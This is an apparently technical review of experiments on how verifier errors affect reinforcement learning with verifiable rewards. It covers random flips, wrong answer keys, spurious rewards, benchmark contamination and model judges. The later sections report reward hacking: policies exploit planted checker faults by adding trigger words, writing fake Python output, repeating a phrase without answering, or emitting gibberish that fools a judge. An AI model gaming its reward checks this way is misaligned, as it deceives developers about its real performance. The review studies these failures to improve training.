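The main sweep therefore used one of the mildest forms of noise for GRPO, and its tolerance figures should not be applied to verifiers that misjudge individual responses. This may partly explain why Cai and colleagues, who flipped individual verdicts, found substantial damage from random errors at J = 0.70, while Plesner and colleagues found almost none at the same value. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they assumed this would do more harm than flipping single responses, which they expected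 to slow training a little and barely affect the final result. That may be right for PPO, which they used, but the comparison above counts against it for GRPO.

### Two model judges and a revised conclusion

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The policy's true score peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a four-billion-parameter judge. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the passing programs, but the smaller judge also accepted many more failing programs.

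Based on this comparison, the first version of the paper recommended raising a verifier's precision even if that lowers its recall, the share of correct responses it accepts. It also concluded that RLVR tolerates up to 15% noise with no significant loss, and that imperfect verification is not a fundamental barrier. The revised version drops the advice about precision and the claim of general noise tolerance. It concludes that imperfect verification can support effective training "in the tested settings", and that overall error rates do not fully describe what a policy learns from a verifier.

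Some of this caution comes from extra runs. In the original data at 40% noise, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.769, below the smaller Qwen3 4B at 0.804. With more runs, the 8B model's average rose to about 0.817 and the order reversed. Peak scores do not differ significantly from clean training at 15% noise (p = 0.31), but they do at 25% (p = 0.03) and 30% (p = 0.02). These p-values are not adjusted for multiple tests. The revised paper notes that a non-significant difference does not show that two settings perform equally well.

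In the judge comparison, Plesner and colleagues measured each judge on the outputs of the policy it had trained. A weak policy submits more wrong answers, which lowers the same judge's measured precision. With only one run per judge as well, the experiment shows that the choice of judge mattered but not which property of the judge was responsible.

The first version also reported, as evidence that the policy had exploited the smaller judge, that training with this judge produced a higher reward but a lower true score. A lenient judge would produce this pattern without any exploitation. For example, a judge that accepts 95% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones passes 82% of the output of a policy that is right 70% of the time. A stricter judge that accepts 90% of correct programs and 15% of wrong ones passes only 80% of the output of a policy that is right 87% of the time. Exploitation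 would raise the judge's false positive rate during training.

Lv and colleagues ran a similar comparison on open-ended questions, using three reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o compared the resulting policies on 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the policy trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, but it beat the policy trained with the 65% model by much more. Here too, the less accurate reward models may make different kinds of errors as well as more of them.

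The revised version of Plesner and colleagues' paper drops two other arguments from the first version. The first version argued that noise might help a policy escape poor solutions, and illustrated this by optimising a two-dimensional mathematical function with many local optima. The revised version notes that this toy problem used a different kind of noise and had no separate test data, so it does not show that flipped verdicts improve generalisation. The first version also argued that Cai and colleagues' results were unreliable because some of their trained models scored below the developers' published figures for the untrained ones. The revised version says this mismatch may come from differences in evaluation, such as prompts and length limits.

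### More responses per question

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (ICML 2026), the compute-scaling test described earlier, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. It added false positives and false negatives at controlled rates. Using more responses per question did not close the gap to training without added errors.

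This may be because the advantage gap, J/σ, does not depend on how many responses the policy generates, apart from small-group effects. At J = 0.5 and 50% accuracy, the gap is 1.0, compared with 2.0 for a clean verifier. Larger groups make the estimate of this weaker signal more precise but do not strengthen the signal, and they make the clean run's estimate more precise too.

### One noisy verifier in two jobs

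Developers also use verifiers after training, to choose the best of several answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Yi Hou used the same noisy verifier for both training and selection, with the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and again on GSM8K. For selection, the untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions, and the verifier picked one per question. For training, the verifier supplied the GRPO rewards for 80 steps.

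| Verdicts flipped | Accuracy with selection | Gain kept by selection | Gain kept by training (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| 50% | 21.1% | about 0% | not tested |

The gain is the improvement over the untrained model's single answers, which were right 20.9% of the time in the selection test. The training figures for 30% noise come from step 60 and a different set of questions, so they are only roughly comparable with the figures for 10% noise. Selection with 30% noise did worse than a majority vote among the 32 answers, which uses no verifier and was right 45.5% of the time.

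Selection does badly because its accuracy, like that of the resampling described earlier, cannot exceed the verifier's precision, which is low on hard questions. Training combines the verdicts on about 20,000 responses in one set of weights, so independent errors largely cancel while the verdicts' shared tendency to favour correct answers accumulates. When errors are random, a developer who judges a verifier by how well it selects answers will therefore underestimate its value for training.

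Hou computed each flip from the text of the response instead of drawing it afresh each time, so a repeated response always got the same verdict. A policy could in principle learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts. But training ran for 80 steps with 32 questions each, which used 2,560 of the 6,400 training questions, so the policy had little or no opportunity to return to a question and exploit the verifier's errors on it.

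Hou argues that GRPO exactly cancels the average effect of the flips, which would explain the small loss at 10% noise. On average, flips at rate ε shift the true reward and multiply it by 1 − 2ε, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. On this account, only some extra variance remains.

The argument confuses expected rewards with actual ones. GRPO normalises the rewards it receives, each of which is still 0 or 1. For the factor of 0.8 at 10% noise to cancel, the standard deviation would also have to shrink to 0.8 of its clean value. It grows instead. When the policy is right 18.3% of the time, Hou's baseline for the training comparison, the clean standard deviation is 0.387 and the noisy one is 0.431:

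$$\frac{1}{0.387} = 2.59 \qquad\qquad \frac{J}{\sigma} = \frac{0.8}{0.431} = 1.86$$

The advantage gap is 28% smaller, so normalisation at this accuracy adds to the loss of signal instead of removing it. At 30% noise the gap is 0.83, or 68% smaller. Whole-group flips leave the standard deviation unchanged but still scale the average advantage by the full factor of 1 − 2ε.

Hou adds that Adam would cancel any remaining scale factor, since it adjusts for the overall size of the gradient. That would be true if noise made all gradients smaller. But normalisation gives the advantages in every group with mixed rewards a variance of one, whether the verdicts are right or wrong. The updates therefore stay about as large as before, while less of each one points towards correct answers.

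The small loss at 10% has simpler explanations. Accuracy was already flattening by step 80 in one of the longer clean runs, so a run that learned somewhat more slowly could end at nearly the same level. The comparison also had only one clean run, and the two runs with 10% noise ended 3.8 points apart. That gap is about 15% of the total gain, so the comparison could not have detected a loss of a tenth of the gain. Hou treats the larger loss at 30% as support for the cancellation argument, but any theory in which random errors slow learning predicts a larger loss at 30% than at 10%.

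### Whether false positives or false negatives cost more

The experimental results conflict on which kind of error to reduce first. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, performance fell faster with false negatives than with false positives, but Rad and colleagues found that policies learned faster with false negatives. In the first version of their paper, Plesner and colleagues attributed the smaller judge's poor results to false positives. They contrasted this with work on TinyV, the judge that rechecks rejected answers, whose developers stress the harm done by false negatives.

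Plesner and colleagues then varied the two error rates separately, but their design cannot show which type of error does more harm. For each group of 16 responses, one draw decided whether all passed tests became failures, and another decided whether all failed tests became passes. If only one of these changes happens, all 16 responses get the same reward (0 for the first change, 1 for the second), so GRPO learns nothing from the group. A run with 30% false negatives and no false positives therefore loses the signal from 30% of its groups, as does a run with the rates swapped. The revised version of the paper proves that swapping the rates makes essentially no difference even when some responses carry the format penalty, since the affected advantages differ by about 0.001% at most, so any difference between two such runs comes from chance.

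To compare the two kinds of error, an experimenter has to flip the verdicts on individual responses. The formula J/σ then predicts that false negatives do less harm than false positives when accuracy is below 50%, and more harm when it is above. The table shows the expected advantage gap in large groups when the verifier makes only one kind of error, at a rate of 30%, so J is always 0.7.

| Policy's accuracy | False positives only | False negatives only |
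|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.43 | 2.43 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 80% | 2.02 | 1.41 |

At 80% accuracy, false positives do less harm because they keep rejections rare, so each one carries a large penalty. Smaller groups narrow these differences but do not reverse them.

This may explain why the two controlled experiments conflict. Rad and colleagues started at about 13% accuracy on programming problems, where the formula implies that false negatives do less harm than false positives. The compute study used school arithmetic, on which the Qwen models' accuracy was probably above 50% for most of their training, where it implies the reverse. If this explanation is right, the more harmful kind of error can change during a single run as the policy improves.

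The effect of verifier errors also depends on the training algorithm. In a course project at Stanford, Budianu and Bejar point out that MaxRL, a method that favours rare successes, is especially vulnerable to false positives on hard questions. It gives each accepted response a weight of (N − K)/K when K of N responses pass. If a false positive is the only one of eight responses to pass, it gets a weight of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. When four of the eight pass, both methods give each accepted response a weight of 1.

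The formula does not apply to the two model judges, because their errors probably depended on the program's content. The smaller judge's poor results are therefore compatible with either ordering for random errors.

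## Experiments with wrong answer keys and rewards unrelated to correctness

Random flips weaken a reward but leave some information about correctness in it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models on rewards with no such information. In one run, a coin toss decided whether each response passed, so J was 0. In another, the answer key contained answers meant to be wrong. A fully wrong key makes J negative, because the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts some wrong ones. The theory of random errors predicts that the first policy will drift and the second will get worse, but both improved by more than 20 points.

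The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows its gains after 300 steps of GRPO.

| What the reward required | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A supposedly wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A lucky coin toss | 21.4 |
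| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

A coin toss can't teach a policy which answers are right, so the 21.4 points gained with coin-toss rewards must have come from something other than the verdicts. Training on true rewards probably produced much of the same improvement. If so, only about 7.7 of its 29.1 points depended on correct verdicts, and even a useless verifier would reduce the gain by no more than that on this test. Coin-toss rewards gave 74% of the gain from a true answer key, but this doesn't show that reward quality hardly matters or that a verifier that errs 15% of the time would be almost harmless.

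The starting score was also misleadingly low. When Shao and colleagues put meaningless Latin placeholder text before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, almost as much as after training with coin-toss rewards. Making it begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" gave 64.4%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the model did much better without the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks the turns of a conversation. Most of the apparent gain from training only raised the model to the level it had already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the baselines in this and similar papers with official scores, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

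The gains from wrong or random rewards mostly disappeared in other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with true rewards. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with true rewards and with rewards for matching the majority answer, but its performance stayed flat or fell when rewards were random or given for wrong answers. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models can arise from random rewards without "genuine capability improvements".

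### Clipping, memorised problems and model strength

Shao and colleagues point out that if most of the responses a coin toss rewards are correct, most of those it penalises are correct too, and GRPO's advantages add up to zero. Rewarding mostly correct responses therefore can't be the reason a coin toss helps.

They attribute the gains to clipping, which limits each update in proportion to the token's current probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, while a token with a probability of 0.02 is capped at 0.024. Random updates can therefore make common tokens more common while clipping holds rare ones back, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

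One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is to write Python code in its reasoning, although nothing runs the code. It did this in 65% of its responses. Of the responses with code, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Coin-toss training raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of responses with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, which accounts for only about half of the observed gain. Other habits must have contributed. For example, Shao and colleagues found that a reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model's scores.

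To test the clipping explanation, they disabled clipping in three ways, and on average the gains disappeared. However, two of the three also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third only removed clipping from the loss, and its results varied widely, with some runs still reaching high scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite with the same model and coin-toss rewards: accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the update. This calculation doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because with random rewards the rest of the update averages out to zero, whereas clipping may push steadily in one direction. Even if each steady push were 17 times smaller than each random one,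 the steady pushes would add up to more after about 300 responses. The unclipped runs are better evidence, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, so it remains unsettled whether clipping causes the gains.

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems and their solutions were in Qwen's training data.

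Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement, rewards assigned by coin toss gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because the type of task changed as well. For example, writing code without running it may help less with long calculations than with competition problems. Memorisation and clipping are also compatible explanations, and Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping brings out the memorised answers.

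AIME, an American mathematics competition, allows a closer comparison because its problems change every year while the format stays the same. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points when coin tosses determined the rewards and 15.3 points with true rewards. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data was collected, the rewards that did not use true answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each set has only 30 problems, so small differences are unreliable, but the pattern is consistent with memorisation.

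Chen and colleagues think that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones do not. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved when coin tosses decided its rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as the larger model in its family, although it may have memorised the same problems, which suggests that memorisation alone is not enough. Memorisation may still be necessary, because they report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base and its teacher.

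Their theory doesn't explain the gains either. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, they calculate that coin tosses destroy on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the signal in favour of correct responses. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula doesn't favour strong models over weak ones. In each case the loss equals the whole signal that a true reward would provide, which leaves no average push towards correct answers. The formula may explain why the accuracy of strong models fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

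Later work makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. Final accuracy depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The effect therefore seems to depend on the combination of starting model, prompt and task. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, but under all three explanations, training with random rewards brings out abilities the model already had.

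### An answer key that was partly right

Developers would not deliberately reward answers at random, but wrong answer keys are common. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced these answers, and a checker had classified them as wrong because they did not match the reference. Zhu and Kang found that eight of a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the reference, and some answers differed from the reference only in form.

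To clean the set, they asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem. They removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched one of these, using first a symbolic checker and then GPT-5 as a judge. After they refined the judge's instructions twice, a manual check of 100 examples found no errors, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. In total, they removed 16.4% of the answers and kept 12,769 problems.

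GPT-5 Pro may have listed some wrong answers as valid, so some of the removed answers may have been wrong. This doesn't affect the experiment, which only needed the remaining answers to be wrong. The first sample is harder to explain, because if 16.4% of the answers were correct, the chance of finding eight or more correct answers in a sample of 20 would be only about 1%. The sample may have been unlucky, or the cleaned set may still contain correct answers.

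Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set of wrong answers. Its accuracy was lower than after training on true answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Shao and colleagues had found a gap of only five points on MATH-500 between training on true answers and training on wrong ones.

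Zhu and Kang attribute the smaller gap to the correct answers in the original set, but their other results suggest this is only part of the reason. When they varied the share of wrong answers in the key, the average loss rose from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss rises roughly linearly, reducing the share from 100% to 84% would recover about 1.5 points, not four. Zhu and Kang also used ten times the learning rate of the other experiment and trained for about 600 steps instead of 300. In their run with only wrong answers, accuracy peaked around step 200 and then fell, so longer training alone would widen the gap.

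Training on wrong answers also reduced the range of problems that the policy could solve. Measuring only single attempts would have missed this, because the policy beat the untrained model with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, its pass@k was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's, while training on true answers raised pass@k throughout. Training on wrong answers also shortened the policy's responses, which averaged 932 tokens on AIME, compared with 1,343 after training on true answers.

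Training on random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as answers was worse still, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike a coin toss, which accepts half of all responses, a random number in the key matches almost none. Most groups of responses therefore provide no training signal, and training usually reinforces only responses that match by chance. Reinforcing these chance matches probably caused the drop in accuracy.

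### The model's typical mistakes as an answer key

The journey question shows how a plausible wrong answer differs from a random error. Suppose the policy gives 16 responses. Four give the correct answer of 180 minutes, six give the common wrong answer of 200 minutes, and six give various other wrong answers. The table gives the average advantage of each response under four conditions.

| Condition | 180 minutes (correct) | 200 minutes | Other mistakes |
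|---|---|---|---|
| Correct key | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct key, 40% chance of flipping the whole group | +0.35 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Key contains a number that no response matches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key contains 200 minutes | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Even with 40% random flips, the average update still moves the model toward the correct answer. If the answer key wrongly lists 200 minutes, training on that question moves the model toward the mistake every time, so repetition reinforces the error instead of averaging it out.

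The effect can also spread between questions when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many of them, such as forgetting to convert units. If the key contains the resulting answers, training on any of these problems reinforces the same habit. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. In their runs, the average reward was 149% higher with wrong answers in the key than with true ones, because the model could already produce the wrong answers easily. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are, was 9% lower on average, so it explored less.

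Wrong keys do not necessarily lower accuracy more than random flips at the same rate. When Plesner and colleagues flipped half of all groups, final scores fell on average. With half of the answers in the key wrong, Zhu and Kang's policies ended only about three to seven points below clean training, because the other half were still correct. The important difference is that random flips at rates below one half leave the correct answer with the highest expected reward, while a wrong key gives the highest reward to the mistake, so more training may not repair the damage.

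It also explains why the correction methods failed. With half of the answers wrong, Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to standard GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. None improved on GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks. The forward correction failed even with the true error rate because it assumes that every question has the same rate. Here the verifier rejects all correct responses on half of the questions and none on the others. For the journey question with 200 minutes in the key, the correction therefore still reinforces every response that gives 200 minutes and penalises every correct one.

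### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors already present in a dataset. In Text2SQL, a model translates a question in ordinary language into a database query, and the verifier runs this query and a reference query and compares the results. The researchers took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used Text2SQL dataset. One of them proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected errors in 372 examples, or 62%.

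Zhu and Kang then trained five models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to DeepSeek-V3.1, on the original and the corrected versions. They list DeepSeek-V3.1 at 685 billion parameters, far more than any model in the experiments with random flips. Models trained on the original annotations were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. The forward correction did not consistently improve accuracy, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected version. The test questions came from a separate part of BIRD in which another group had corrected 161 of 498 examples, so errors in the test should have had little influence on the results.

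This is the best evidence that wrong answer keys matter in practice, because the errors were natural and the loss appeared in every model. The loss may have been larger than it would be elsewhere, because the error rate was very high, at 62%, and each model went through the 600 examples ten times, which gave it many chances to learn the particular mistakes. The corrected training and test data may also share conventions, such as which columns a query should return, that the original annotations lacked. A policy could score higher by learning these conventions without getting better at the underlying task.

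*Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary of the work by its sponsor, Bridgewater AIA Labs, calls the impact of noisy data "destructive and fundamental to RLVR". The results support the ceiling reading of that claim, because a wrong key changes which answer earns the most reward. They don't support the threshold reading, because a key with 10% wrong answers lowered performance by only 1.5 points. The fall after step 200 also fits the over-optimisation reading, although the key in that run had no correct answers. These results don't conflict with Plesner and colleagues' findings, because the flips in that study were random.

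### Controls that make a gain count as evidence

A benchmark gain is evidence about a verifier only if the policy would not have made the same gain without informative verdicts. The most direct control is to repeat the training with coin-toss and format-only rewards and measure the gain above the better of the two. This can change the conclusion considerably. For example, Lv and colleagues' policy scored 5.64 points higher with clean rewards than with their reward for stock phrases. With 40% of the rewards randomly flipped, it scored 1.81 points higher than with the stock-phrase reward, so the flips removed about two thirds of the gain that depended on correctness.

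For a fair baseline, experiments should also test the untrained model with the best of several prompts, both with and without the chat template. Otherwise, an improvement that a different prompt would have produced may be attributed to training. To rule out memorisation, the test should use problems written after the model's training data was collected, or newly generated ones. Asking the model to complete truncated problems is an easy additional check, though a model may remember a solution without being able to reproduce the question.

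Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family, because results on Qwen have often failed to transfer to others. They also recommend repeating runs and reporting pass@k along with single-attempt accuracy. Repeating runs is especially important with random rewards, because Shao and colleagues saw the same settings produce both gains and losses. Researchers studying wrong answer keys also need to check that the answers are actually wrong, and to use the same learning rate and number of steps for the clean and faulty runs.

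The Text2SQL comparison meets several of these conditions. It used models from four families, the same training settings for both versions of the data, and a corrected test set. A format-only run would show how much of each model's improvement depended on the reference queries.

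## Experiments with errors the model can learn to trigger or avoid

Egashira and colleagues studied verifier errors that depend on a response's wording or format, whose effects can't be seen in experiments with random flips or wrong answer keys. They chose a task that a program can check perfectly, planted one faulty rule at a time in the checker, and used the original checker to measure true performance.

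### Planted errors on an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four responses to each, so the models could not memorise the verdicts on particular questions. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. The table shows their accuracy on 500 fresh questions.

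| Fault planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed equation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
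| Accepts any response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The rule against displayed equations only delayed learning. The policies stopped writing equations in that format, the false negative rate fell, and training continued almost as it would with a perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues also describe the effect of random errors as a delay, but this is partly a judgement that the model would catch up with longer training. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

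An even harsher rule rejected every response in English. At the start, the false negative rate was close to 100% and J was close to zero, so the theory of random errors would predict almost no learning, but both models learned after a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its responses with repetitive English words that the language detector failed to recognize as English.

Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage. Under the 10% tolerance, the verifier accepted almost every response by about step 50, so nearly all advantages were zero and learning stalled. The "Certainly" rule also led to a plateau, and some of the improvement before the plateau may not have come from better arithmetic. The untrained Qwen model already scores 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, which makes it favor more likely words. Training could therefore have produced much of the rise to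 64.3% just by making the policy less random.

Only the "python" rule made both models collapse. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps.

### Conditional advantage

The two trigger words had different effects because the policies learned different behavior along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with "Certainly!" and then did the arithmetic as usual, but with "python", they wrote Python code that was never run and made up its output. One of these made-up outputs was −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

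Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage response $y_i$ would have under a perfect verifier. In the journey example, correct responses have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones have −0.58. A phrase that appears in one correct and one wrong response therefore has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while a phrase that appears only in wrong responses has one of −0.58.

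To test the measure, they searched 10,240 responses from the untrained model for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing one particular phrase. Four of these runs show the range of results.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
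| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, which made learning plateau. When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared. The policy dropped "let me verify" and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. But when the phrase was "reason step by", which comes from the prompt's instructions, the policy learned to keep repeating it without ever answering.

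In the analysis by Moya and colleagues, the reinforcement of an accepted error grows with the error's share of accepted responses. A rare phrase is reinforced only weakly, so what the model learns from correct responses can outweigh that reinforcement and eliminate the phrase. Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by multiplying conditional advantage by initial frequency, but this does not rank the four runs correctly. "Let me verify" has a negative product but did the least harm, so the two numbers have to be considered separately.

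Conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a collapse than for predicting one. A developer could estimate it before training by carefully checking a sample of responses, but only for triggers that someone already suspects.

### The same fault in a different form, or with a different policy

A smaller error region can be worse than a larger one. For a true answer of 100, the 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues also tried one-sided versions, such as accepting only 100 to 110. The one-sided rule accepts fewer wrong answers, so it starts with a lower false positive rate and a higher J, but it led to lower true performance, especially for OLMo. A policy whose guesses scatter around 100 can pass the one-sided rule more often by shifting them towards 105, whereas shifting them in either direction doesn't help under the two-sided rule.

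The outcome also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the fault that ruined the other models had no effect on it. Under the tolerance rule, however, it did worse than the other models, collapsing at every threshold except 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that rewarding nearly correct answers did not push this model to improve because it could already produce them.

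They also made some of the faulty rules fire only part of the time. When the "python" rule fired 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the policies no longer exploited the rule and learned almost normally. A policy that writes useless code can earn at most 0.8 or 0.5 under these rules, which is less than an accurate policy earns, so accuracy is again the best strategy.

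### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on every tenth step, runs that had previously plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" rule, the policy still collapsed, but more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step to prevent the collapse.

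In most cases, the policies kept producing the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so the steps that used it provided no training signal and the policies learned only from the perfect verifier. If the perfect verifier is used on every tenth step, only 50 of 500 steps are useful.

Spreading the perfect checks over all steps may work better than using them only on every second step. If the "python" rule fires independently for each response with a probability of 50%, this is equivalent to sending a random half of the responses to the perfect verifier. In that run, the model stopped exploiting the trigger, whereas using the perfect verifier for every second step usually left the trigger in place. When checks are spread out, an error that the verifier catches and a correct response can appear in the same group, so GRPO can favour the correct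 one. This comparison is indirect because Egashira and colleagues did not set out to compare ways of distributing the checks.

### Correct answers that a rule checker rejects

Planted rules show what can happen, but the faults in verifiers people use are unplanned. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answered problems from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset, and the checker rejected 226,000 responses that had the required format. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual review of 200 found only one mistake. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected, would be lower than 38.5% if the checker accepted most correct answers.

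Xu and colleagues then trained two Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions. Early in training, the checker found no correct response in about 50% of groups, but only 35% of groups actually had none. In the other 15%, the checker rejected every correct response, so the groups provided no training signal. These were rare successes on hard questions, from which a policy can learn most.

Using the 1.5-billion-parameter TinyV to recheck each rejection added about 6% overhead to training. It raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10 points on that test but by an average of only 0.2 points on the other three. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 6.4 points on HardVerify-Math and by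 an average of 1.6 points on the others.

The small gains on the ordinary tests may be underestimates, because the faulty checker also graded those tests and could have rejected correct answers there too. But Xu and colleagues chose training questions on which the checker was known to reject correct answers, so a typical dataset would probably benefit less.

In the arithmetic experiment, policies avoided wrongful rejections by changing their format. This is harder when the reference answer contains words or unusual notation, because the policy would have to guess the exact form the checker accepts. Xu and colleagues found that such language differences were the most common cause of wrongful rejections, and that about 20% of responses during training were correct but rejected. Errors that depend on the question like this can permanently remove part of the training signal.

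### Model judges that accept empty answers

Huang and colleagues found that more than 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but that the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models and on harder datasets. The researchers therefore built a hybrid verifier, in which a judge reviews every answer that the rules reject. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge, this design raised the score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%, the two-point gain mentioned earlier.

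They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled verdicts. Among responses that the rules had rejected, the share of correct ones it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. However, the fine-tuned judge worked less well as a source of reward. After about 450 training steps, the judge's reward jumped while the true reward, as measured by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. Even its best checkpoint, from before the collapse, scored only 55.6%.

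The rules gave no protection, because a hybrid verifier sends every wrong response that the rules reject to the judge. A different type of judge, xVerify, gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout training.

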